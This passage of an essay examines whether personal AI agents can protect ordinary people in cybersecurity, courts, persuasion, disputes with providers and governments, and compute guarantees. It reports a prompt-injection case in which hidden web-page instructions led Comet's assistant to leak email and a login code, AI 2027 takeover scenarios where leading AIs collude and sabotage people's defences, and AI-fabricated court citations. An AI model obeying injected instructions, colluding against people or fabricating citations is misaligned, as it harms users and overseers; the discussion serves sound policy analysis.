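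An agent as strong as the attacker's therefore helps in finding a program's flaws, but only the developer needs one. The program's users just have to install the repaired version, and a modest agent can do that for them.

Anthropic tried to give developers this parity and a head start. In April 2026 it let eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, use an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. It also gave access to more than 40 others that maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first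 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

Repairing software flaws takes much longer than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had repaired 97, according to company figures quoted in a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026). By September it had reported about 2,300, according to figures collected in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repairs, but its public ledger showed only 202. Even by the higher count, maintainers repaired about 95 flaws a month between May and September, and at that pace the rest would take another 20 months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

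The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Large companies can also assign paid staff to repairs. But volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and people everywhere depend on that software too. A better agent on their own phones won't speed up its repair.

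### Who gets the strongest defences first

Restricted release keeps a dangerous model away from attackers for a while, but it also keeps most defenders waiting. Even after Anthropic expanded the programme in June, only around 200 organisations had access. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Some had spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Later in June, the US government cut off access to the model's successor, Mythos 5, and then let Anthropic restore it only for organisations the government had approved.

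Since August, Anthropic has let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, without using the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a malicious customer can't steer the model towards an attack. Under a public guarantee, a frontier system could similarly check the software on everyone's phone without giving three hundred million people direct access to the system.

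Individuals can now apply for direct access too, but only at the lowest of three levels. They need a paid plan and a government photo ID, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. People on the free plan can still use ordinary models to review code and repair known flaws.

How much the wait matters depends on how far ahead the restricted models are. Bruce Schneier doubts that they are ahead at all. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he rejects the common view that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. In the earlier *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), he cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model anyone could use, was comparable to Mythos. He adds that the security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

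Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used open-source library, Aisle found six and Mythos Preview found one. Aisle found its six without knowing what to look for, which is harder than reproducing a known result. It combines several models with its own security expertise, which apparently made up for the lack of a restricted model.

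The experts Axios interviewed think many companies can defend themselves adequately by doing the basics, such as controlling access to data and fixing known flaws promptly. Axios also cites Verizon's figures for 2025, in which at least a fifth of incidents hit companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. Only about a quarter of those attacks exploited a flaw in a system, so a better tool for finding flaws would have done little to prevent the rest. Almost any competent agent could handle a household's basics, which are even simpler: installing updates promptly, using a different password for each account and requiring a second step at login.

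### A threshold that moved

HAWK was a method for making digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a program. Its designers wanted it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years without finding a serious weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who did not specialize in the field, found one in 60 hours for about $100,000.

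For the smallest version of HAWK, the discovery cut the expected work of an attack from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. To gain as much from hardware alone, an attacker would have needed 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as many computers. The discovery harmed no one because nobody had put HAWK into use, and larger versions remained impractical to attack.

Doubling the length of HAWK's keys would have restored its original strength but made it less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. Its designers withdrew it from the competition. One of them, Leo Ducas, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that they had gone "one step too far" compared with methods that are already standard. A bigger safety margin always slows a system down, but it helps only if somebody finds a faster way to break the system.

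The AI's lead over human experts may have been small in this case. Three or four earlier attacks had come close, according to Ducas, and a human reached similar results later the same week. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack used well-known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

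Green expects some thresholds to be sturdier than others. Symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one key, are deliberately messy and hard to untangle. Mythos also improved an attack on the most important of them, AES, but only on a version weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven, and the attack is still far from practical. Public-key methods, which include digital signatures, depend on a few neatly structured mathematical problems, and Green thinks too few people have studied them to rule out better attacks. A person's encrypted files may therefore be safer than the signature her phone uses to check that an update is genuine.

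An owner can do little herself if someone secretly breaks her phone's signature method. She doesn't choose the method, and her agent probably couldn't tell that it had been broken. She depends on standards bodies and manufacturers to find the weakness first and replace the method. Anthropic told the designers of the HAWK signature method about a weakness in June and published its results in July. If HAWK had been in wide use, an intelligence agency that made the same discovery might have kept it secret for years.

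### The argument for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that society should invest heavily in shared defences. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a superhuman AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", because finding every attacker would require watching everyone all the time, and a powerful AI could take over that surveillance and use it to attack.

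Like Zuckerberg, Buterin expects cybersecurity to favour defenders eventually, once all developers can use superintelligent tools to find flaws in their software before releasing it. Some flaws will survive in less important programs. Buterin admits that most experts are less optimistic.

Buterin's public health example shows how a threshold can protect people who have no AI at all. A disease dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. He suggests that cleaner indoor air might cut transmission fourfold, instant testing threefold, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5, which makes 18-fold in total. Measles is one of the most contagious diseases, infecting about 12 to 18 people per case where nobody is immune, but it would hardly be able to spread after such a cut. These factors are rough guesses, but they show how several imperfect defences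 can combine into a very good one.

Buterin accepts that defence fails when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He therefore supports open-weight models and public AI, which would help others keep up, and wants to slow the development of superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He sees defensive technology as a complement to limits on the strongest actors.

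Kokotajlo (2025), who led the writing of *AI 2027*, doubts in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that defenders could keep up with a stronger AI. He fears that they would lose if they were six months behind, because the stronger AI might think of something they had missed or sabotage their defences. An open-weight model could easily be that far behind the strongest private system. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson replies that a takeover and the building of physical defences would both take years, so a six-month lag matters less.

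Abram Demski raises a different problem in that discussion. If the leading AI systems were all working together against people, they would also be designing people's defences, and they could design them badly. To catch up, people would then need an AI that they could trust and that was nearly as capable as the leading systems.

Kokotajlo also points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since they can't put everyone in body armour. Protecting potential victims directly makes more sense for software, where one repair protects every user.

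### Courts and bureaucracies

In a lawsuit, as in an application to the English rent tribunal, the relative strength of the two sides matters only once a person has taken part. A defendant who doesn't respond in time usually loses automatically, however weak the claim. In *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020), the Pew Charitable Trusts reported that defendants lost more than 70% of debt collection lawsuits this way in the American courts for which data were available. Fewer than 10% of defendants had a lawyer. An agent that noticed the summons, explained it and helped file a response would prevent many of these defeats.

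Bureaucracies have similar thresholds. The health policy organisation KFF found that in 2023, Americans with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and that insurers reversed 44% of the denials that were appealed. Of 1,000 denials, people might appeal ten and win about four. Those who appeal now probably have unusually good cases, so the success rate would fall if everyone appealed. But if agents appealed all 1,000 and won only 10% of the time, 100 claims would be paid.

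Limited help may not be enough once both sides are arguing in earnest. James Greiner and colleagues tested this with human help in two randomised trials in Massachusetts. All the tenants could get limited assistance, such as advice and help with forms, and some were also offered a lawyer for the whole case. In one court, about two-thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. In the other court, the offer made no clear difference, perhaps because the courts, clients and lawyers' tactics were different.

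An AI agent may know far more law than the people who give tenants limited legal help, but it can't replace a lawyer in the courtroom. In March 2025, Jerome Dewald tried to have an AI-generated avatar present his case to a New York appeals court, and the judges stopped the video within seconds. A tenant with an excellent agent may still have to answer the judge's questions alone. Her agent also can't supply missing evidence, such as a receipt she didn't keep or the testimony of a witness who won't come.

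A weak agent can leave its owner worse off. By late 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 court decisions worldwide that dealt with invented citations and other AI fabrications, many of them filed by people without a lawyer. In 2024, a Missouri appeals court ordered Jonathan Karlen, who was representing himself, to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal costs after most of the cases he cited turned out to be fictitious. An agent with a legal database can easily check whether a case exists, so a guaranteed minimum should include that check.

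Courts can also limit the stronger side's advantage. California, for example, generally doesn't allow lawyers to represent either side at a small claims hearing. Page limits have a similar effect. Suppose a tenant has 11 units of effort and her landlord, who has a paid agent, has 103. If the merits are even, she has a 10% chance of winning. If the court accepted no more than 10 units from each side, her chance would rise to 50%. Such limits would also reduce the flood of motions that Daly fears.

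Zuckerberg's lawyer for everyone would therefore help most the people who now lose without contesting their cases, and would help less a tenant in a long, evenly balanced case.

### Persuasion

AI is already better at persuasion than most professionals. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

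Covert persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 21 points.

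This is good news for anyone who worries that an everyday assistant could quietly change people's politics, although a chatbot used by millions might still swing a very close election. The persuasion that worked best was done openly, which suggests that warnings alone, such as an assistant labelling a message as persuasive, may not protect people much.

An assistant should catch false and misleading claims without trying to stop people from changing their minds for good reasons. In a study of nearly 77,000 people published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate, and that these methods affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Both findings are encouraging for a weaker assistant, because a persuasive opponent may make mistakes the assistant can catch, and a larger opponent may not be much more persuasive.

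Buterin proposes that everyone have an AI that is loyal to them, runs on their own device and analyses what they read. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have a slightly weaker superintelligence on her side. An early example he mentions is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for rumours and suspicious links.

Experiments on AI as a defence against falsehoods have had mixed results. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, short conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But DeVerna and colleagues found in the same year that an AI's fact-checks did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, even though the AI recognised 90% of the false ones. People believed true headlines less when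 the AI mistakenly called them false, and believed false headlines more when the AI was unsure about them.

Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but people still need to know when to trust them. Neither experiment tested Buterin's proposal, because no second AI was trying to persuade people of the opposite. Someone who is being deceived may see no reason to consult an assistant. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why, if defences tend to keep up, nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions caused by AI.

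A fixed rule may protect against fraud better than an argument. Suppose a widow tells her agent to hold any payment over $500 to a new recipient for 24 hours and to notify her son. The rule works as well against a brilliant swindler as against a clumsy one, as long as neither can talk her into switching it off. This is close to a threshold defence, and the agent needs very little intelligence to apply it.

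### Arrest and confiscation

An agent can't stop police officers from arresting its owner, however intelligent it is. Zuckerberg acknowledges, in the essay Meta published, that the police and the military have more weapons and gather more intelligence than citizens do. An agent can help check a government only by getting other people to act.

A weaker agent can, for example, record what happens to its owner. In May 2020, the teenager Darnella Frazier filmed a Minneapolis police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck. Her video contradicted the police department's first account and helped convict the officer of murder, but neither she nor the other bystanders could save Floyd.

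An agent can also help its owner appeal, but even a complete victory may come years too late. Indiana seized Tyson Timbs's $42,000 Land Rover in 2013 after he sold a small amount of drugs. He took the case to the US Supreme Court, which ruled in his favour in 2019, and he got the car back in 2020. A good agent might have saved him some time and legal fees, but the state would still have kept the car while he waited for the courts.

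Even encryption is a limited defence against a government. The police may be unable to read a phone they seize, but they can pressure the person who knows the password. In Britain, refusing a lawful order to hand over a password or key is a crime and can lead to prison.

Organising offers more hope when many people share a grievance. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied large resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones, partly because soldiers and police more often refused to act against nonviolent crowds. Agents could help millions of people coordinate such a campaign. But if a government used machines for much of the work of soldiers and police, fewer people could refuse its orders. The government's own AI might also identify the organisers before a crowd formed.

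### Where a minimum is enough

Most of these conflicts have one part that a modest agent can handle and another that depends on relative strength or on institutions:

| Domain | What a good minimum can secure | What it can't secure |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted data | Secrecy, while nobody has a shortcut | Finding the shortcut before an attacker does |
| Computer security | Updates and safe logins | Finding unknown flaws before an attacker does |
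| Courts and bureaucracies | Timely responses and routine appeals | Victory in long, evenly balanced cases |
| Persuasion and fraud | Basic fact-checks and delays on payments | Victory in an open-ended argument |
| State force | A record and an appeal | Judges, officials and officers who will act on them |

A defender needs systems as capable as the attacker's to find unknown flaws and cryptographic shortcuts, but one defender can do this search for everyone. The search that weakened HAWK cost about $100,000, or roughly 0.03 cents per American. A government that wants to protect people's computers would therefore do better to pay for standards bodies and open-source projects to use frontier systems than to buy every household a slightly better agent.

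Legal arguments are harder to share, because one that prevents a tenant's eviction may not apply to her neighbour's lease. The tenant needs either an agent about as good as her landlord's or a court that limits how much advantage his agent gives him.

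## Who can turn the agent or the allowance against its holder

Even if a tenant's agent is as good as her landlord's, it helps her only while it works for her. The company that runs it can change it or shut it off, the websites it needs can block it, and a government can ban it or stop paying for it.

### What the provider can do

On 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and complained. OpenAI brought it back within days, but only for paying subscribers, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The change probably gave most people a better model, but those on the free plan could not refuse it.

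A provider can also ration the same model more tightly. In early 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort that Claude Code, its programming agent, puts into each answer. Boris Cherny, who leads the product, said users had complained that it consumed too many tokens. But according to Fortune (2026), many users objected that Anthropic had not drawn attention to the change, and some suspected the company was short of computing capacity. Anthropic denies that it degrades its models to cope with demand.

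Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. If people asked for help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would secretly make the answers less useful, for instance by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page document on the model's safety tests, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

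Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) that it worries about speeding up other developers whose AI is as dangerous as its own but who may lack comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. Critics thought the company was protecting its lead. According to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

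Anthropic apologised within two days and made the restriction visible. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and affect fewer harmless requests. This explanation is technically plausible, but it also means that any provider in a hurry has a reason to hide its restrictions.

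The restriction remains. At first, flagged requests went to an older model, and the user saw a notice each time. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the restriction. Developers pay for such a refusal even when they receive no output, and Anthropic says this charge discourages large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Developers now at least know to look elsewhere, but Konwinski's objection that the decision was not Anthropic's to make also applies to the visible version.

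This shows that a provider can weaken answers on a topic of its choosing, although none of it would have affected a tenant's rent appeal. If a provider did weaken its answers about rent appeals, the tenant would struggle to notice. Suppose an agent used to win 60% of its users' disputes and now wins 50%. Someone would need the results of nearly 400 disputes from before the change, and as many from after it, to have a good chance of telling the drop from bad luck. A consumer organisation could run that many test cases, but a provider might recognise the tests and behave better during them, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

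Closing an account is easier to notice and can do much more damage. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and Google closed his account. He lost his email, photos and phone number, so the detective could not reach him to say the police had cleared him. Google still refused to restore the account. Someone whose agent handles her job search, bank and medical appointments would have more to lose.

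A provider can also leave the agent running and steer its choices. Many American travel agents used to find flights with Sabre, a reservation system that belonged to American Airlines. The airline had its own flights listed ahead of competitors' more convenient ones. Travel agents booked mostly from the first screen, so even an honest one could serve the airline without meaning to. US regulators banned such biased listings in 1984. Meta's planned fee on sales made through Muse would create a similar temptation for Meta.

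### Meta's private mode

Zuckerberg compares Meta's promised private mode to WhatsApp, where only the sender's and the recipient's devices can read a message. An agent in the cloud is harder to protect, because it has to read an email to answer it. One solution is to run it in a sealed part of a chip that the data centre's staff can't inspect. The user's phone first checks a cryptographic certificate that identifies the software running there. Apple has used a system like this since 2024 and publishes the software for outside experts to examine.

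If Meta did the same, a user's phone could refuse to send anything to a version of the agent that nobody outside Meta had examined. Besides protecting privacy, this would make it much harder for Meta to secretly substitute a worse version. But Meta could still raise the price, slow the agent down or close the user's account.

A private mode also makes misuse harder to catch. Zuckerberg wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, which Meta could hardly do for conversations it can't read. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. If other companies do the same with their best models, people may have to choose between a private agent and a stronger one.

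### The websites an agent has to use

A loyal agent is of little use if the websites it needs won't let it in. The most important legal case on this so far is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. The AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it would not authorise this. Perplexity declined to label the assistant so that Amazon could recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the main federal law against hacking and a similar California law.

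On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary ban while the case continues) against Perplexity's AI agents. The court thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the ban on hold before it took effect and overturned it on 4 August. It reasoned that it is the customer who accesses Amazon, using Perplexity's tool, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The institute had filed a brief asking the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

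MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected the bid on 10 September. It quotes Judge Milan Smith's view that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

This is a real but narrow victory for people who use agents. Retail Insight Network notes that the appeals court ruled only on the facts it had so far and set no general principle about agents. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) suggests that companies may now rely more on their terms of service. Amazon could then close the account of a customer who used an agent, and she might value her account more than saving $5 on a kettle.

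Amazon has both legitimate and self-interested reasons to keep agents out. In August 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave showed that hidden instructions on a web page could trick Comet into reading a user's email and giving away a login code. A shop that handles fraudulent orders has good reason to worry about such attacks. But Amazon also earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and an agent looking for the cheapest suitable kettle doesn't need advertisements.

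Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Resist Platform-Controlled AI Agents and Champion User-Centric Agent Advocates* that agents that platforms control could increase surveillance, make it harder for users to leave and strengthen the companies that already dominate the internet. They want people to have "agent advocates" instead, which users control and which serve users' interests. To make this possible, they recommend public access to compute, technical standards that let agents work across services, and market regulation.

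Their warning applies both to today's platforms and to the companies that hope to replace them. Perplexity's interests match its users' when it seeks access to Amazon, but they may diverge once shops offer to pay it for recommendations. A court victory for an agent's maker therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will serve its users' interests.

### Governments and the intelligence curse

Governments can withdraw an agent quickly. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models off for everyone. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of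 millions of people because of one narrow way around the product's safeguards.

A government order cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for 19 days while the company negotiated with the government. Anthropic's tests found that weaker models could also identify the software flaws that had alarmed the government. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how access returned on 1 July with a new filter, which also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so a guaranteed service built on an older model would have kept running. Guaranteeing people the best available agent is therefore more vulnerable to such orders than guaranteeing them a good one.

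A government can also let a guarantee decline because it has less reason to look after people, as Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in "The Intelligence Curse" (2025). They start from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. Most governments need taxes from productive workers, so they have a selfish reason to provide schools, hospitals and reliable courts. A government funded by oil needs little more than some engineers and an army. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to have the same effect everywhere, because governments and companies could get their income from machines.

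Suppose a government spends $150,000 to educate a child, who then earns $600,000 more over her lifetime as a result. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets $180,000 back, so even a ruler who cares nothing for her will pay for the school. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $100,000, the government gets back only $30,000 and loses $120,000. It will then pay for the school only if it cares about her, or if she and others can force it to.

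The curse is not inevitable. Drago and Laine cite Norway, which already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and Oman, whose ruler spent oil money on development while he faced a rebellion. They recommend making AI safe without centralising control of it, spreading AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and strengthening democracy.

Political scientists disagree about how strong the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that, over the long run, countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over oil profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If they are right, it matters who collects the profits from AI. A government that owned the data centres could resemble an oil state,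 while one that taxed a few private AI companies would depend on those companies rather than on its voters.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has the longest-running universal payment in the United States. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the principal but not spend it. In 1982, Alaska began paying nearly every resident an equal annual dividend from the fund's earnings, and state law soon tied the amount to average earnings over five years.

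The dividend became very popular. In 1999, when the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, 83% said no. But the state had abolished its income tax in 1980, and when oil prices collapsed after 2014, it was left with a large budget deficit. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for dividends, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050.

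A state senator and two former senators sued, and in August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the state. The state constitution generally forbids setting revenue aside for a particular purpose in advance, and the court found that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for dividends coming out of it. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it, even though state law sets a formula for the amount.

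| Year | Dividend | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First payment |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Last payment before the veto |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor vetoes about half |
| 2020 | $992 | Oil prices fall during the pandemic |
| 2022 | $3,284 | High oil prices and an election; includes $662 of energy relief |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Includes about $298 of energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Less than a third of the 1982 payment after inflation |

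Alaska's fund grew from about $53 billion in 2016 to more than $80 billion in 2025. But since 2018 the state has used the fund's earnings to pay for schools, the police and other services as well as dividends. In 2025, the state withdrew roughly $3.8 billion and spent less than a fifth of it on dividends.

This history only partly supports Drago and Laine. Alaska's government cut the dividend because it was short of money, and residents got some of it back as public services. But it could have brought back an income tax instead, which would have taken more from people with high incomes. An equal cut per person hurts a poor family of five far more than a rich couple. Voters also kept some influence. Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore full dividends, though he could not get the legislature to pay them consistently.

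Alaskans still work, pay local taxes and vote, so they are in a much better position than people whose labour nobody needs. Even so, their popular payment lost most of its value without anyone abolishing it. An annual allowance of compute would likewise compete with schools and hospitals for funding every year. Alaska's constitution did protect the fund itself, which suggests that a public stake in data centres may last longer than a promise to share what they produce.

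### Loyalty and the freedom to leave

The law could require agents' providers to be loyal to their users. Lawyers and trustees already have this duty and may not take secret payments to act against the interests of the people they serve. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that online companies should have similar duties towards people whose data they hold. Such a duty should bar an agent's provider from secretly weakening the agent's answers, favouring shops that pay the provider, or revealing a user's negotiating limit to the other side. The provider could still openly raise its price or close the service, and a lawful government order would override the duty.

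Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If a company earns its money by influencing users, a vague duty to those users may change little. A specific ban on certain payments would be easier to enforce. At the end of 2012, Britain banned financial advisers from taking commissions on the investments they recommended. The ban removed a conflict of interest, but advisers had to charge clients directly, and many people with small savings went without advice. A ban on commissions for shopping agents might endanger agents that are free to use, unless a government or paying subscribers covered the cost.

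Users also need a practical way to leave a provider that treats them badly. After three years of working for someone, an agent has a memory of her preferences, her contacts and her open disputes. If she can take this memory to another provider, she is harmed less when her current one worsens the model or raises the price. EU law already lets people transfer data they have given to a company, but regulators don't apply this right to conclusions the company has drawn about them. Much of an agent's memory consists of such conclusions, so the right would have to cover them too.

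Portability would also have to work after a provider closes an account. The father in San Francisco needed his data most after Google had locked him out. An automatic weekly copy, stored somewhere the provider doesn't control, would have saved most of it. But portability can't help if every provider imposes the same restriction, or if a government orders all of them to stop service.

### A right to bring an agent

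Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use an online service should normally be able to send an authorised agent in their place. The agent needs no entitlement of its own, because it uses the one its user already has. The agent should identify itself, and websites should publish how they treat agents. A website could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and would have to choose the mildest restriction that works. If 50,000 agents rushed to buy 2,000 concert tickets, for example, the seller could limit each customer to two tickets instead of banning agents.

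Requiring agents to identify themselves makes sense only if they also have a right to be admitted. As long as Amazon can block any agent it recognises, Perplexity has a good reason to hide its assistant.

Since 2018, EU law has required banks to let licensed companies view a customer's payment account or start payments from it, if the customer agrees. A bank can refuse for reasons such as suspected fraud, but it has to report the refusal to a regulator. A similar rule for shops, landlords and booking services would stop them from shutting agents out or closing the accounts of people who use them. The rule would also need to require the same terms for customers with and without an agent, because a shop that recognises agents could quote them higher prices. It would not protect people from a disloyal agent provider.

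### Models on one's own or shared hardware

An open-weight model on a person's own computer offers the best protection against a provider. The developer can't change it remotely or read what its user asks, and the user doesn't need an account that the developer could close. The user may have to accept a weaker model, and the model keeps any bias that its developer trained into it. It still needs access to other companies' websites. A government could ban the model, but it would have to find and search people's computers to remove it.

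A cooperative could run a larger model than most people can run at home. Under Nam's assumptions for South Korea's free service, a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips could serve about 5,700 people whose agents each used 200,000 tokens a day. Such a server costs around $500,000, or about $90 per person, plus electricity and staff. If a stronger model needed ten times as much computing, fewer than 600 people could share the server, at about $900 each.

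On 25 November 2026, members of the Inference Cooperative, who jointly run an AI service, approved a group that will explore what hardware they want, propose options and maintain any hardware the cooperative owns. Members must approve every change in computing infrastructure, according to the cooperative's *Compute Working Group*. If members can't agree on a proposal, the group will go dormant until there is demand for one. Members with a vote can stop their provider from quietly replacing a model, which Muse's users cannot do. But a majority could ration the service or restrict what a minority uses it for.

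A cooperative that rents its computers also depends on their owner. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, citing posts that encouraged violence, and Parler was offline for about a month. Buying hardware avoids this risk but takes capital. Governments could lend compute cooperatives the money, as the United States did for rural electricity. In the mid-1930s, only about one American farm in ten had electricity from a power line. Cooperatives connected most of the others within two decades, largely with low-interest federal loans. A government that later turned hostile could stop lending, but would find it harder to seize machines that thousands of members already owned.

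### Constitutional protection

A constitution can protect a guarantee from ordinary budget politics. If Alaska's constitution had set the dividend formula as well as protecting the fund, Walker could not have vetoed half the dividend, and later legislatures could not have ignored the formula. A constitutional compute guarantee should set a share of capacity instead of a fixed amount, and require the government to distribute it without an annual vote. The guarantee would not stop a private provider from weakening an agent unless it also bound private companies, which many constitutions do only to a limited extent.

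Even a clear constitutional right can take years to enforce. Washington State's constitution makes funding education the state's "paramount duty". In 2012, the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature was spending too little on schools. It held the legislature in contempt in 2014, began fining the state $100,000 a day in 2015 and did not find that the state had complied until June 2018. Washington's legislators also answered to parents and teachers, who could vote, strike and move away. If a government no longer needed people's work or taxes, a court that ordered it to keep funding a compute allowance would have less public pressure behind it.
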